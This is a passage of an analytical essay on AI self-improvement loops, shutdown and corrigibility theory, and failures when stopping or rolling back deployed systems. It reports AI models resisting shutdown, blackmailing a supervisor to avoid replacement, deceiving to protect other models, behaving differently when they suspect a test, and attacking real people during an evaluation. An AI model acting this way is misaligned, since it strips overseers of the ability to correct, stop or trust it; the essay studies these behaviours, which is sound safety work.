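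This measures only one stage of training, though it sounds much more dramatic than a doubling. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, have about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference comes from reinforcement learning. The period before the jump was also unusually slow. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart. The test sample is small, and the figures may not correct for a change in how the models divide text into pieces.

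gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that ordinary catching up could explain the bend. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power to do it. That would be an overhang running down, and the trend should then flatten again. I.e. the steep line would be a one-off and wouldn't show that AI is speeding up AI.

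### Do these measurements identify R?

They don't, and a short calculation with Burtsev's model shows why. Suppose growth in staff and computing power raises baseline research productivity by a steady proportion $n$ each year. If $R$ is constant and below 1, progress settles at a steady speed at which this growth just makes up for the part of hardening that feedback doesn't cover:

$$v = \frac{n}{\sigma(1-R)}.$$

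If better AI tools raise $R$ from 0.5 to 0.75, then $1-R$ halves and the speed doubles. So AI can cause the entire doubling, without faster growth in compute, while $R$ stays below 1. The speed might also double early on with $R$ above 1, but progress would then keep accelerating until hardening catches up, instead of settling at a steady speed.

The best public test is therefore probably whether the pace of progress levels off over the next few generations of models. Even that result will be hard to interpret if investment or hardening changes at the same time. Burtsev says that existing data don't separately identify $a$, $\chi$ or the relevant hardening, and that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for $R$ to be above 1.

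METR's report should still raise people's estimates of how likely self-sustaining acceleration is. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into links from capability to research labour, from labour to total research effort, and from effort back to capability. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than previously estimated. The second gets only a small update, because a doubling without a compute bottleneck rules out the most pessimistic economic views but not a later bottleneck. Davidson slightly raises the estimate for the third, since some recent progress came from AI being easier to improve than expected. Together, these changes are a moderate update, which seems about right given how much of the evidence is missing.

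### Which brakes weaken the loop?

Brakes can change the speed of research, the gain that gets through, the transfer between laboratories or the delay. The table applies Burtsev's equation to a single laboratory with $R = 1.5$, a delay of six months, and a research speed at which a lead would fade with a time constant of six months if there were no feedback. The starting numbers are invented.

| Change | $R$ | What happens to a lead |
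|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | Doubles every 20 months |
| Research at half speed | 1.5 | Doubles every 28 months |
| Delay doubled to 12 months | 1.5 | Doubles every 30 months |
| Half as much gain gets through | 0.75 | Halves every 30 months |
| Research stopped completely | 1.5 | Stays the same until research restarts |

**Speed.** Caps on training compute or research staff give overseers more time, and a complete stop freezes the loop while it lasts. But when research restarts, $R$ is where it was, unless someone has used the time to change something else. Working at half speed also increases the amplification for each step in capability. In the time the laboratory needs to make what used to be one year of progress, a lead now grows by 80% instead of 53%, because feedback has more time to return.

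**Gain.** A company could limit how far models may work on their successors, which lowers $a$, or require human review of AI-written changes before they go into the next model, which can lower $\chi$. Only brakes of this kind can bring a single laboratory's gain from above 1 to below 1. Review does this only if it rejects or holds back a substantial part of the work. Burtsev points out that people can stay closely involved while almost all of the gain gets through. These limits are hard to verify from outside, and may slow safety research that uses the same tools unless it is exempt.

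**Transfer.** Better security and less sharing of training methods can bring a network's gain below 1, as in the three-laboratory example. They don't reduce self-gain, so they can't stop the loop inside a laboratory where self-gain is above 1.

**Delay.** A compulsory testing period before researchers may use a new model lengthens the loop's delay, $\tau$. This lowers the maximum rate at which leads can grow, however much computing power the laboratory has, but doesn't change whether they grow. The delay has to be in the developers' loop, because a delay in the overseers' loop, between a warning sign and a working brake, makes AI development harder to control. A testing period helps most if the overseers get their results early in it.

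Several people at the leading companies are discussing a different kind of limit, based on pretraining loss. Pachocki (2026) proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this loss be used to set shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that laboratories would adopt common limits on loss and wait at each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures but notes that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Laboratories held at a loss limit could rely more on reinforcement learning, or use the wait to find better training methods. In Burtsev's terms, such a limit caps part of capability but may not lower the gain from the models researchers already have.

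### Correcting the course during self-improvement

Control theory also offers a more hopeful argument, that developers could keep a self-improving system aligned by correcting errors as they appear, rather than by slowing it down. Much of the older writing on alignment assumed that developers would have to give an AI exactly the right values before it began to improve itself, because any small error would grow from one generation to the next. That reasoning makes the task look hopeless, but it would also rule out sending a rocket to Mars, since no launch angle is accurate enough to survive turbulence and uneven thrust. Engineers get rockets there by measuring their path and correcting it along the way.

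On this view, developers should start with a reasonably well-aligned model, test it after every round of self-improvement and correct any drift before the next round. They could correct it through further training or by directly adjusting the model's internal activity. They wouldn't need a perfect theory of how values change, because feedback can work even when the theory is partly wrong, and simple controllers often manage complicated systems. Developers can also pause self-improvement after each round, whereas they can't pause a rocket in flight. Drift then doesn't grow while they measure it, so their own slowness does much less harm.

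I find the rocket comparison persuasive against the claim that alignment must be perfect from the start.

The comparison gives much less reason to think that correction will work in practice. Corrections have to push in the right direction, and in an inverse response they at first push the wrong way. Developers also need measurements they can trust, but a model that recognises an alignment test may behave well only during the test. Pausing after each round is easy only if the system accepts the pause. A mostly aligned model probably would, but unlike a rocket, a badly aligned model might resist being corrected.

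## Can trying to shut down or replace a model provoke the behaviour it is meant to stop?

Developers can correct a model between rounds of self-improvement only if the model does not resist, and according to an old argument, most goals give an AI system a reason to resist. Stuart Russell puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. The same is true of a machine built to cure cancer or calculate digits of pi. Philosophers call this *instrumental convergence*, because very different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful.

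The argument shows that survival helps a machine fetch the coffee, but not that the machine will resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have several goals, and one of them may be to respect what people ask of it. Resisting would then serve one goal and damage another. It's even harder to show that the machine would cause a catastrophe, since a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals an agent might have. So the argument needs a further premise about what the agent cares about and how much. That's a fair criticism, but it's only reassuring if developers know their model's goals, which they can't yet check reliably.

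### The dangerous interval

If the threat of shutdown provokes anything, it does so after the model learns of the plan and before the plan takes effect. A model can't react to a shutdown it doesn't know about, or after it has been turned off.

Suppose a running model carries a small, constant risk each day and would otherwise run for another $D$ days. Suppose also that the announcement multiplies the daily risk by $m$ until the shutdown, $d$ days later. If the shutdown works, it lowers total risk only when

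$$md < D.$$

If the model has 90 days left to run and the announcement raises the risk tenfold, the notice has to be shorter than nine days. If the announcement doesn't affect the model, $m$ is 1 and any notice shorter than 90 days is short enough. These numbers are invented, but $m$ needs measuring because the limit on notice depends on it.

Shutting a model down without notice is probably the right fix in an emergency, but it's barely possible for a planned retirement, because customers need time to move to another model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page publicly lists current and recently retired models, and a model with web access could read it. Russell also expects capable machines to act preemptively, before anyone announces a shutdown. If he's right, a policy of surprise shutdowns might spread the danger over the whole time a model is in use.

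If a model keeps running when it should have stopped, the shutdown has failed, but the danger hasn't necessarily increased. In an inverse response, the threat of shutdown or replacement causes the model to do something harmful that it wouldn't otherwise have done. Most of the experiments measure whether the shutdown failed.

### A button and three choices

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues named the desired property *corrigibility*. In Thorstad's summary, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

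Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that a certain kind of agent will try to prevent or cause a press of its shutdown button if it prefers one outcome to the other, however slightly. Suppose the agent values the future at 10 if the button stays unpressed and at 4 if someone presses it. The chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. Trying to prevent a press is then worth $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 4 = 9.4$, while leaving the button alone is worth 7 and trying to cause a press is worth 4.6, so the agent tries to prevent a press. If the two values were swapped, it would try to cause one.

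The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows. Thorstad replies with the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when asked. A request to shut down can likewise change an agent's choice, because it is evidence that carrying on would be dangerous, and because an agent that cares about people's wishes has a reason not to defy them.

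The first of these reasons works well for an emergency stop but badly for a routine retirement, so this reply is weakest for the kind of shutdown companies carry out most often. In a routine retirement, the company needs the computing capacity for a newer model, and its request gives no information about whether the old one is doing harm.

### When does an agent want an off switch?

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives a precise model of how a shutdown can give a robot information about what a human wants. The robot moves first, and can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off. It shares the human's goals but isn't sure what they are.

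In this example, the action is worth 10 to the human if the robot has understood the human correctly and −8 if it hasn't. If the robot is off, the value is 0.

| Robot's choice | Robot 60% sure it's right | Robot 95% sure it's right |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2.8 | 9.1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, human never errs | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| Wait, human errs one time in five | 4.2 | 7.5 |

Waiting is worth more when the human reliably stops bad actions and permits good ones. A robot that is 60% sure its action is good does better by waiting as long as the human errs less than about 35% of the time. If it is 95% sure, that limit drops to about 4%. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting and loses something if the human ever errs.

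Later work supports this conclusion under weaker assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any beliefs and any human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show that when the human is boundedly rational, the robot must still be uncertain about human preferences for it to leave the switch alone. The bottom row of the table shows that this uncertainty isn't sufficient.

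If a model defers to humans because it is uncertain about their preferences, it may have less reason to defer as it becomes more capable. Learning those preferences better makes it more confident, which weakens its reason to defer unless its overseers improve too. *The Oversight Game* (2025) avoids relying on uncertainty. Its agent repeatedly chooses between acting alone and asking, and its incentive to ask comes from rewards it has learned. This approach depends on whether training has produced the right rewards.

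### Agents that don't mind, and agents that want to stop

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied a different source of resistance: learning from past interruptions. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for carrying boxes in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains on half the days, and people then interrupt the outdoor work. A robot that learns from average results gets an average of 0.5 for working outside, so it learns to stay indoors, where nobody interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that some learning methods don't develop this bias. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates what an action is worth if the agent chooses freely afterwards, so the interruptions don't lower its estimates. Sarsa, another standard method, needs a small modification to avoid the bias.

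That solves the problem for interruptions that override a learning agent's actions, but it doesn't cover an agent that reads in an email that it will be replaced and works out how to respond.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid games to have no preference between a short game and a long one. According to Thorstad, the agents chose each length about equally often and did nearly as well as possible within each. But they stay neutral even when one length is much better. If a short game yields one coin and a long one yields a hundred, a perfectly neutral agent still picks each half the time, and averages 50.5 coins instead of 100. Thorstad calls such losses a safety tax and doubts that the evidence for catastrophic resistance is strong enough to justify a large one.

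The most unusual proposal gives the AI the primary goal of being shut down. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a system inside two enclosures. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that a system with any worrying capability can escape it and reach an off switch just outside. The outer one is as strong as possible. A system too weak to reach the switch pursues its secondary goal of being useful, while a dangerously capable one reaches it and turns itself off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires that a safe agent neither block nor cause its own shutdown. Conitzer's proposal deliberately drops the requirement that the agent not cause it.

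Conitzer states four assumptions under which developers would never create a dangerous system this way:

1. For every dangerous set of capabilities, some strictly lower set is enough to reach the switch.
2. Developers try out a system between those two levels before they try a dangerous one.
3. That system goes straight to the switch and uses it.
4. The developers then stop building stronger systems.

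The proof is by contradiction. If someone had built a dangerous system, an earlier system would already have turned itself off, by the first three assumptions, and nobody would have gone on to build the dangerous one, by the fourth.

Conitzer acknowledges that these assumptions are strong. The second requires capabilities to rise without large jumps, which is harder to count on if progress has doubled in speed, as METR estimates for Anthropic. The third is doubtful for a language model trained into finishing every task, since it might put off its shutdown until the secondary goal is done. The fourth requires developers to respond to a shutdown by stopping, but they could instead strengthen the inner enclosure and try again. An agent whose goal is to be off also has dangerous intermediate goals, such as changing the world to make sure that nobody turns it back on. The idea looks more useful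 as an addition to other methods than as a substitute for them, and Conitzer presents it that way too.

### What did models do when they expected a shutdown?

Early evidence came from questionnaires. Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2023 that larger models expressed stronger preferences for preserving their goals, and that more training on human feedback increased the preference for avoiding shutdown, according to a short review in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026). But a model's answers may have little to do with its behaviour.

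In 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which its model Claude 4 worked with a fictional company's email. The emails implied that a supervisor who was having an affair planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This is the clearest example of how a shutdown plan could provoke harm, because the model resorted to blackmail in response to the plan and before it could take effect. However, researchers wrote the scenario, and they included a secret, a deadline and a single person to pressure.

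Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies whether people can keep control of AI systems, ran a much larger test without such a plot. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) is the full version of work that Palisade began to release in 2025. It covers 13 models and, according to *Shutdown resistance*, an entry in an online database on AI governance, more than 100,000 trials. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, it was told that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

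With no instruction about shutdown, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted it in 88% to 95% of trials. Telling them in the user's message to allow shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when also told that the shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, but in only 2% when told that it took priority over every other instruction. Models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) than in the user's message, and the highest rate of interference despite an explicit instruction was 97% (95% confidence interval 96% to 98%).

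These trials show a shutdown mechanism failing, but not an increase in danger, since the model only used the extra time to do more maths. They also compare different prompt wordings, rather than harmful behaviour in matched groups of models with and without the threat of shutdown.

Several studies from 2026 extend the picture:

- **A robot.** Palisade Research reported in February that a model controlling a robot also resisted shutdown. Explicit instructions to allow it reduced the resistance but didn't end it in simulated trials.
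- **Swapped roles.** A benchmark called TBSP asks a model whether to go ahead with a software upgrade, once as the deployed system and once as its proposed replacement. As *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes it, the benchmark counts a model as biased if it invents switching costs when it would be the one to go, then dismisses the same costs when it would be the one to arrive.
- **Other models.** Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested seven models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on orders that would shut down a different AI. Toback (2026), in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, describes models defying the orders to protect the other system, and Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that they used deception to do so.
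- **Training.** Researchers fine-tuned models on single replies that treated continued operation as worth preserving, then had an AI auditor talk to them in 36 scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that the trait carried over. One conversation scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation because the model argued hard for staying on, though it neither refused nor deceived anyone.

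The test that swaps roles is the best designed of these, because it changes only the model's own stake and keeps the facts of the upgrade the same. This comes close to providing a comparison without a threat, which the Palisade trials lack. The study of other models complicates the theory, because the coffee argument gives a model no direct reason to save a different one. Perhaps the models had learned a general reluctance to delete AI systems from reading their training text. The fine-tuning result makes that more plausible, because it shows how easily training on a few kinds of reply can produce pleas against shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* notes that a preference for staying on in a test doesn't show that the model has a motive to survive.

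### Was it just unclear instructions?

For the Palisade trials, the answer seems to be mostly yes. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reran the set-up and found that resistance vanished, including in o3 and o4-mini, once the prompt said that complying with shutdown came first. The models also complied perfectly when asked to shut down after finishing the task.

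Thorstad reports another result from that work. When the researchers told models that they were being shut down so they could be wiped and replaced with a more capable system, the resistance disappeared. If announcing a replacement provoked resistance, telling them this should have increased it.

Training probably explains a lot of the original behaviour. A commenter on *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade's first post about the work, suggests that reasoning models behave as if they were still in training and a hidden grader would score them on the finished task. On that view, a model keeps going because it treats stopping as failing. This is like the coffee argument, except that the model acts from a trained habit instead of a plan. It also predicts the DeepMind researchers' finding that the conflict goes away when stopping becomes part of the task.

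Thorstad concludes that the trials provide little evidence about catastrophe. They involve a single, harmless task, and most of the trouble that remained after clear instructions came from one model. That seems right about motives, but it's less comforting for anyone who has to stop a system in an emergency, when the message may be hurried or ambiguous and the system may be in the middle of a job. A shutdown instruction that works only with the right wording is unreliable whatever the reason, although better wording and better training are much easier to provide than a cure for a survival drive.

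### Models that suspect a test

The scenarios might also be so unrealistic that models recognise them as tests. This objection has become much stronger in 2026. In a test before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found that the model considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A year or so earlier, according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in only 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, and previous models in 1% to 3%. The institute's report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, concludes that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

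Considering the possibility isn't the same as believing it, but the 96% figure makes it impractical to solve the problem by keeping only the runs in which the model never raised the question. Out of 100 runs of a shutdown test, about four would remain. If the model complied in all four, its true rate of resistance in such runs could still be as high as 53%, at the usual 95% confidence. With 1,000 runs, about 40 would remain, and if the model complied in all of them, the limit would be about 7%. Even then, those runs might differ from the others in some way that affects whether the model resists.

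It would help to know whether models behave better or worse when they suspect a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found awareness of a test shaping a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but gave little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. Evidence from outside shutdown tests is mixed. In a quick experiment on cheating, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. This suggests that tests can make a new model look better than it is.

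Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. The six models they tested behaved less safely in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved its success rate in opposite directions. This could matter a great deal for shutdown tests, because a model has a reason to carry on if it thinks the maths problems are a test of persistence, and a reason to stop if it guesses the real purpose.

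A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't excuse bad behaviour, though. During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. In replications, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In shutdown tests, resistance is therefore stronger evidence than compliance, because a model that resists could also resist a real shutdown that it mistakes for a test, and one that complies may have done so only because it recognised the test.

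### Can a company lower the incentive?

*Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, gives safety as one reason for the commitments. In the company's evaluations, some Claude models had been motivated to take misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Its other reasons include the interests of users and researchers and the possible welfare of the models. Anthropic committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to holding "retirement interviews", structured conversations about the model's view of its retirement. It also hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the whole process (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*).

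Thornley's button shows how this could work. With the numbers used earlier, the agent gained $9.4 - 7 = 2.4$ by interfering with the button rather than leaving it alone. Suppose a commitment to preserve the weights raises the value of the shutdown future from 4 to 8. The gain from interfering then falls to $0.4 \times (10 - 8) = 0.8$. In the theorem, any gain is still enough to make the agent interfere. But if interfering also carries an expected loss of 1, for instance because people may catch the agent, that loss would deter it only after the commitment.

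Commitments to store a model's weights can only reduce its resistance to shutdown if it resists in order to preserve itself. If it resists in order to finish a task, storing the weights doesn't help, because shutdown still interrupts the task. The Palisade results look more like the second case, and the blackmail scenario might be either, so it's unclear how much of the resistance seen so far, if any, the commitments address.

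Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the commitments work. A decline in resistance among newer Claude models wouldn't settle the question, because Anthropic changes the training at the same time. A proper test would put the same model through the same replacement scenario with and without the commitments, and include a version with no replacement. It would also have to check that the model believes what it reads. A model that suspects the threat is fictional has little reason to trust the promise, and researchers have told these models many invented stories about their own shutdown.

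## What can go wrong when a deployed system is stopped or rolled back?

Stopping a machine can cause harm even when the machine doesn't resist being stopped. In July 2013, a locomotive caught fire at the head of an oil train parked on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. Firefighters cut its fuel and turned off the breakers in the cab, as the railway's instructions directed. But the locomotive had been supplying air to the train's brakes, and the engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train without them. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled more than seven miles downhill into Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law handles the power to halt dangerous systems, notes that regulators responded with rules for securing stopped trains.

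The firefighters had removed something the train depended on. Rolling back software is also risky because the older version may have its own faults.

### Putting the old code back

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012 it installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held Power Peg, a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg, so when the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag started the old program. Power Peg originally stopped once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and never retested the rest, so the server kept sending orders without limit.

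Knight's staff looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempted fix, described in the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. It lost more than $460 million. The SEC doesn't say how much of this was due to the rollback. If orders were spread evenly over the servers, the rollback would have increased the flow of faulty orders about eightfold.

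The rollback did lasting harm and would never have started to help, so it wasn't an inverse response. The main reason for the harm was poor preparation. Disconnecting from the market would have worked, but staff had no clear guidance on when to do that, and no one had acted on 97 automated emails about the error that arrived before trading began.

The rollback restored the old code but not the conditions it was written for. Something similar could happen with an AI model. A company can bring back last month's model in a day, but by then its prompts, tools and connected software may all be designed for the new one.

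### A car that moved and cars that waited

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again. It dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour before stopping.

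The second movement was a safety measure. Cruise had designed its cars to pull over out of traffic after some collisions and stay where they were after others. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the car pulled over because its software misclassified this collision as a side impact. The car's estimate of its location was also wrong (Carrier Management, 2024). According to the timeline in Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), remote staff connected within about five seconds, but the car was already pulling over by then. It might have continued for up to 100 feet if a fault check on its wheels hadn't cut the manoeuvre short. The woman survived her injuries (Carrier Management, 2024).

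Pulling over is usually reasonable. The car keeps moving for a few more seconds to get out of a lane where someone might run into it, so even a successful pullover can have a small inverse response. In this case, the movement itself caused lasting harm that no later benefit could make up for. It happened because the car acted on a wrong diagnosis before anyone could check it. Koopman argues that after a probable collision with a person, the car should have needed at least a remote operator's approval before moving again.

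Waymo, which runs a larger fleet of driverless taxis, had a similar rule for a different hazard, and it caused a different problem. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company set up these checks early on, out of caution, and had not yet adjusted them to the size of its fleet.

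On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Some traffic lights were out by noon, but Waymo's driverless cars coped for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for help began to far exceed their usual volume, answers slowed, and cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all of them related to dark traffic lights. In over 96% of the stops the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it.

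A queue like this can go from normal to hopeless with very little extra load. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, The Voice of San Francisco reports from a city hearing. Suppose all of them are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds, so that they can answer 140 a minute. At 135 requests a minute, hardly anyone waits. At 150 a minute, the backlog grows by ten every minute, and after 55 minutes a car that asks for help waits about four minutes for an answer. (The request rates and the 30 seconds are invented.)

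Most of the harm was to other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent most of 53 minutes on hold. The agency says it's hard to separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

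Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. A plain delay explains this late peak at least as well as an inverse response does. The backlog had been building for an hour by then, and Waymo let passengers finish their trips before it sent the cars to park or return to depots. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, observed that some cars were also blocking each other, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first. Nobody knows how many cars would have stalled if service had continued. The case is best described as a failure of preparation, because stopping to ask was safe for one car but Waymo hadn't planned for hundreds doing it at once.

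Waymo has since changed the rule. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo director told a hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). That removes the bottleneck but also a check when the streets are unusually chaotic. The trade may well be worth it, since the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the outage. The change doesn't solve the wider problem of cars that stop together. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the parking area for the city's fireworks, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026).

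### Overload that outlasts its cause

In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), Nathan Bronson and colleagues describe computer systems that run well until a trigger overloads them, and then stay overloaded after the trigger has gone. They call this a metastable failure. A feedback loop, which they call the sustaining effect, keeps the system overloaded.

Retries are the classic example. Suppose that a server can process 100 requests a second and normally receives 70. Programs that don't get an answer in time ask again, up to three attempts in all. Then:

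1. A brief fault halts the server, and a queue builds up.
2. The fault ends, but the queue is now so long that every answer arrives after the program has given up on it.
3. Each request therefore turns into three attempts, so the server receives 210 a second and can process only 100.
4. The queue keeps growing, and the server spends all its time on answers that nobody is waiting for.

The server could handle 70 new requests a second before the fault, and its capacity is still 100 attempts a second. But each request is now attempted three times, so the server can recover only if new requests fall below about 33 a second, less than half the load it could handle before.

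Restarting the server empties the queue, which helps if someone also holds back the incoming requests. Otherwise a restart can make things worse, because it may wipe the cache, a fast memory where many systems keep recent answers. If the cache normally handles nine requests in ten, the database behind it then gets ten times its usual work and may be too slow to refill it. Bronson and colleagues recommend strong corrective action, such as sharply cutting the load or rebooting. These failures are fairly common in big systems. Lexiang Huang and colleagues reported in 2022 that such failures had caused at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade.

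Waymo's blackout had some of the conditions for a self-sustaining overload. Waiting cars added to the congestion, and city dispatchers who couldn't get through had to call again. But the trigger was still present for most of the evening, so the episode doesn't show that the overload would have continued without it. The same risk is plausible for AI agents, but apparently no one has measured it. If a company shuts off a model that thousands of automated agents rely on, their repeated requests could overload the service as it comes back, or the weaker model that replaces it. Perez adds that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, which someone has to deal with one by one.

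### Blocking ChatGPT in Italy

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI added an age check, clearer privacy information and a way to object to the use of personal data in training.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe, using their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In their first study, of more than 8,000 users, Italian output fell by around 50% over the first two business days and then recovered. Searches for tools to get around blocks rose, as did the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. In a later version with over 36,000 users, less experienced programmers produced more and better code for a while without ChatGPT, but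 experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

Output dipped briefly and then recovered, which resembles an inverse response, but the study didn't measure danger. The recovery came at least partly from people getting around the block, rather than from the benefit the regulator wanted. The regulator still got its privacy changes within a month, so these workarounds didn't defeat the order. They would matter much more for a stop meant to keep a dangerous capability away from a few determined people, who are the most likely to look for a way around it.

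### Rolling back a language model

The best-known rollback of a language model went well. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, and OpenAI later wrote that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Before the release, the model had seemed slightly off to some expert testers, but the company gave more weight to good results in its other tests. Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem quickly. The next day it started a full rollback, which it spread over about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

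OpenAI didn't report that anything got worse in the meantime. The old version had been in use only days earlier, so little around it had changed and there were few newer fixes to lose. Going back to a much older version is riskier. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but many users objected, and within days it restored GPT-4o for paying users. Later that month, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o, so restoring the older model also brought back a documented weakness. How much harm this did is undocumented, and OpenAI restored the model because customers wanted it, not as a safety measure.

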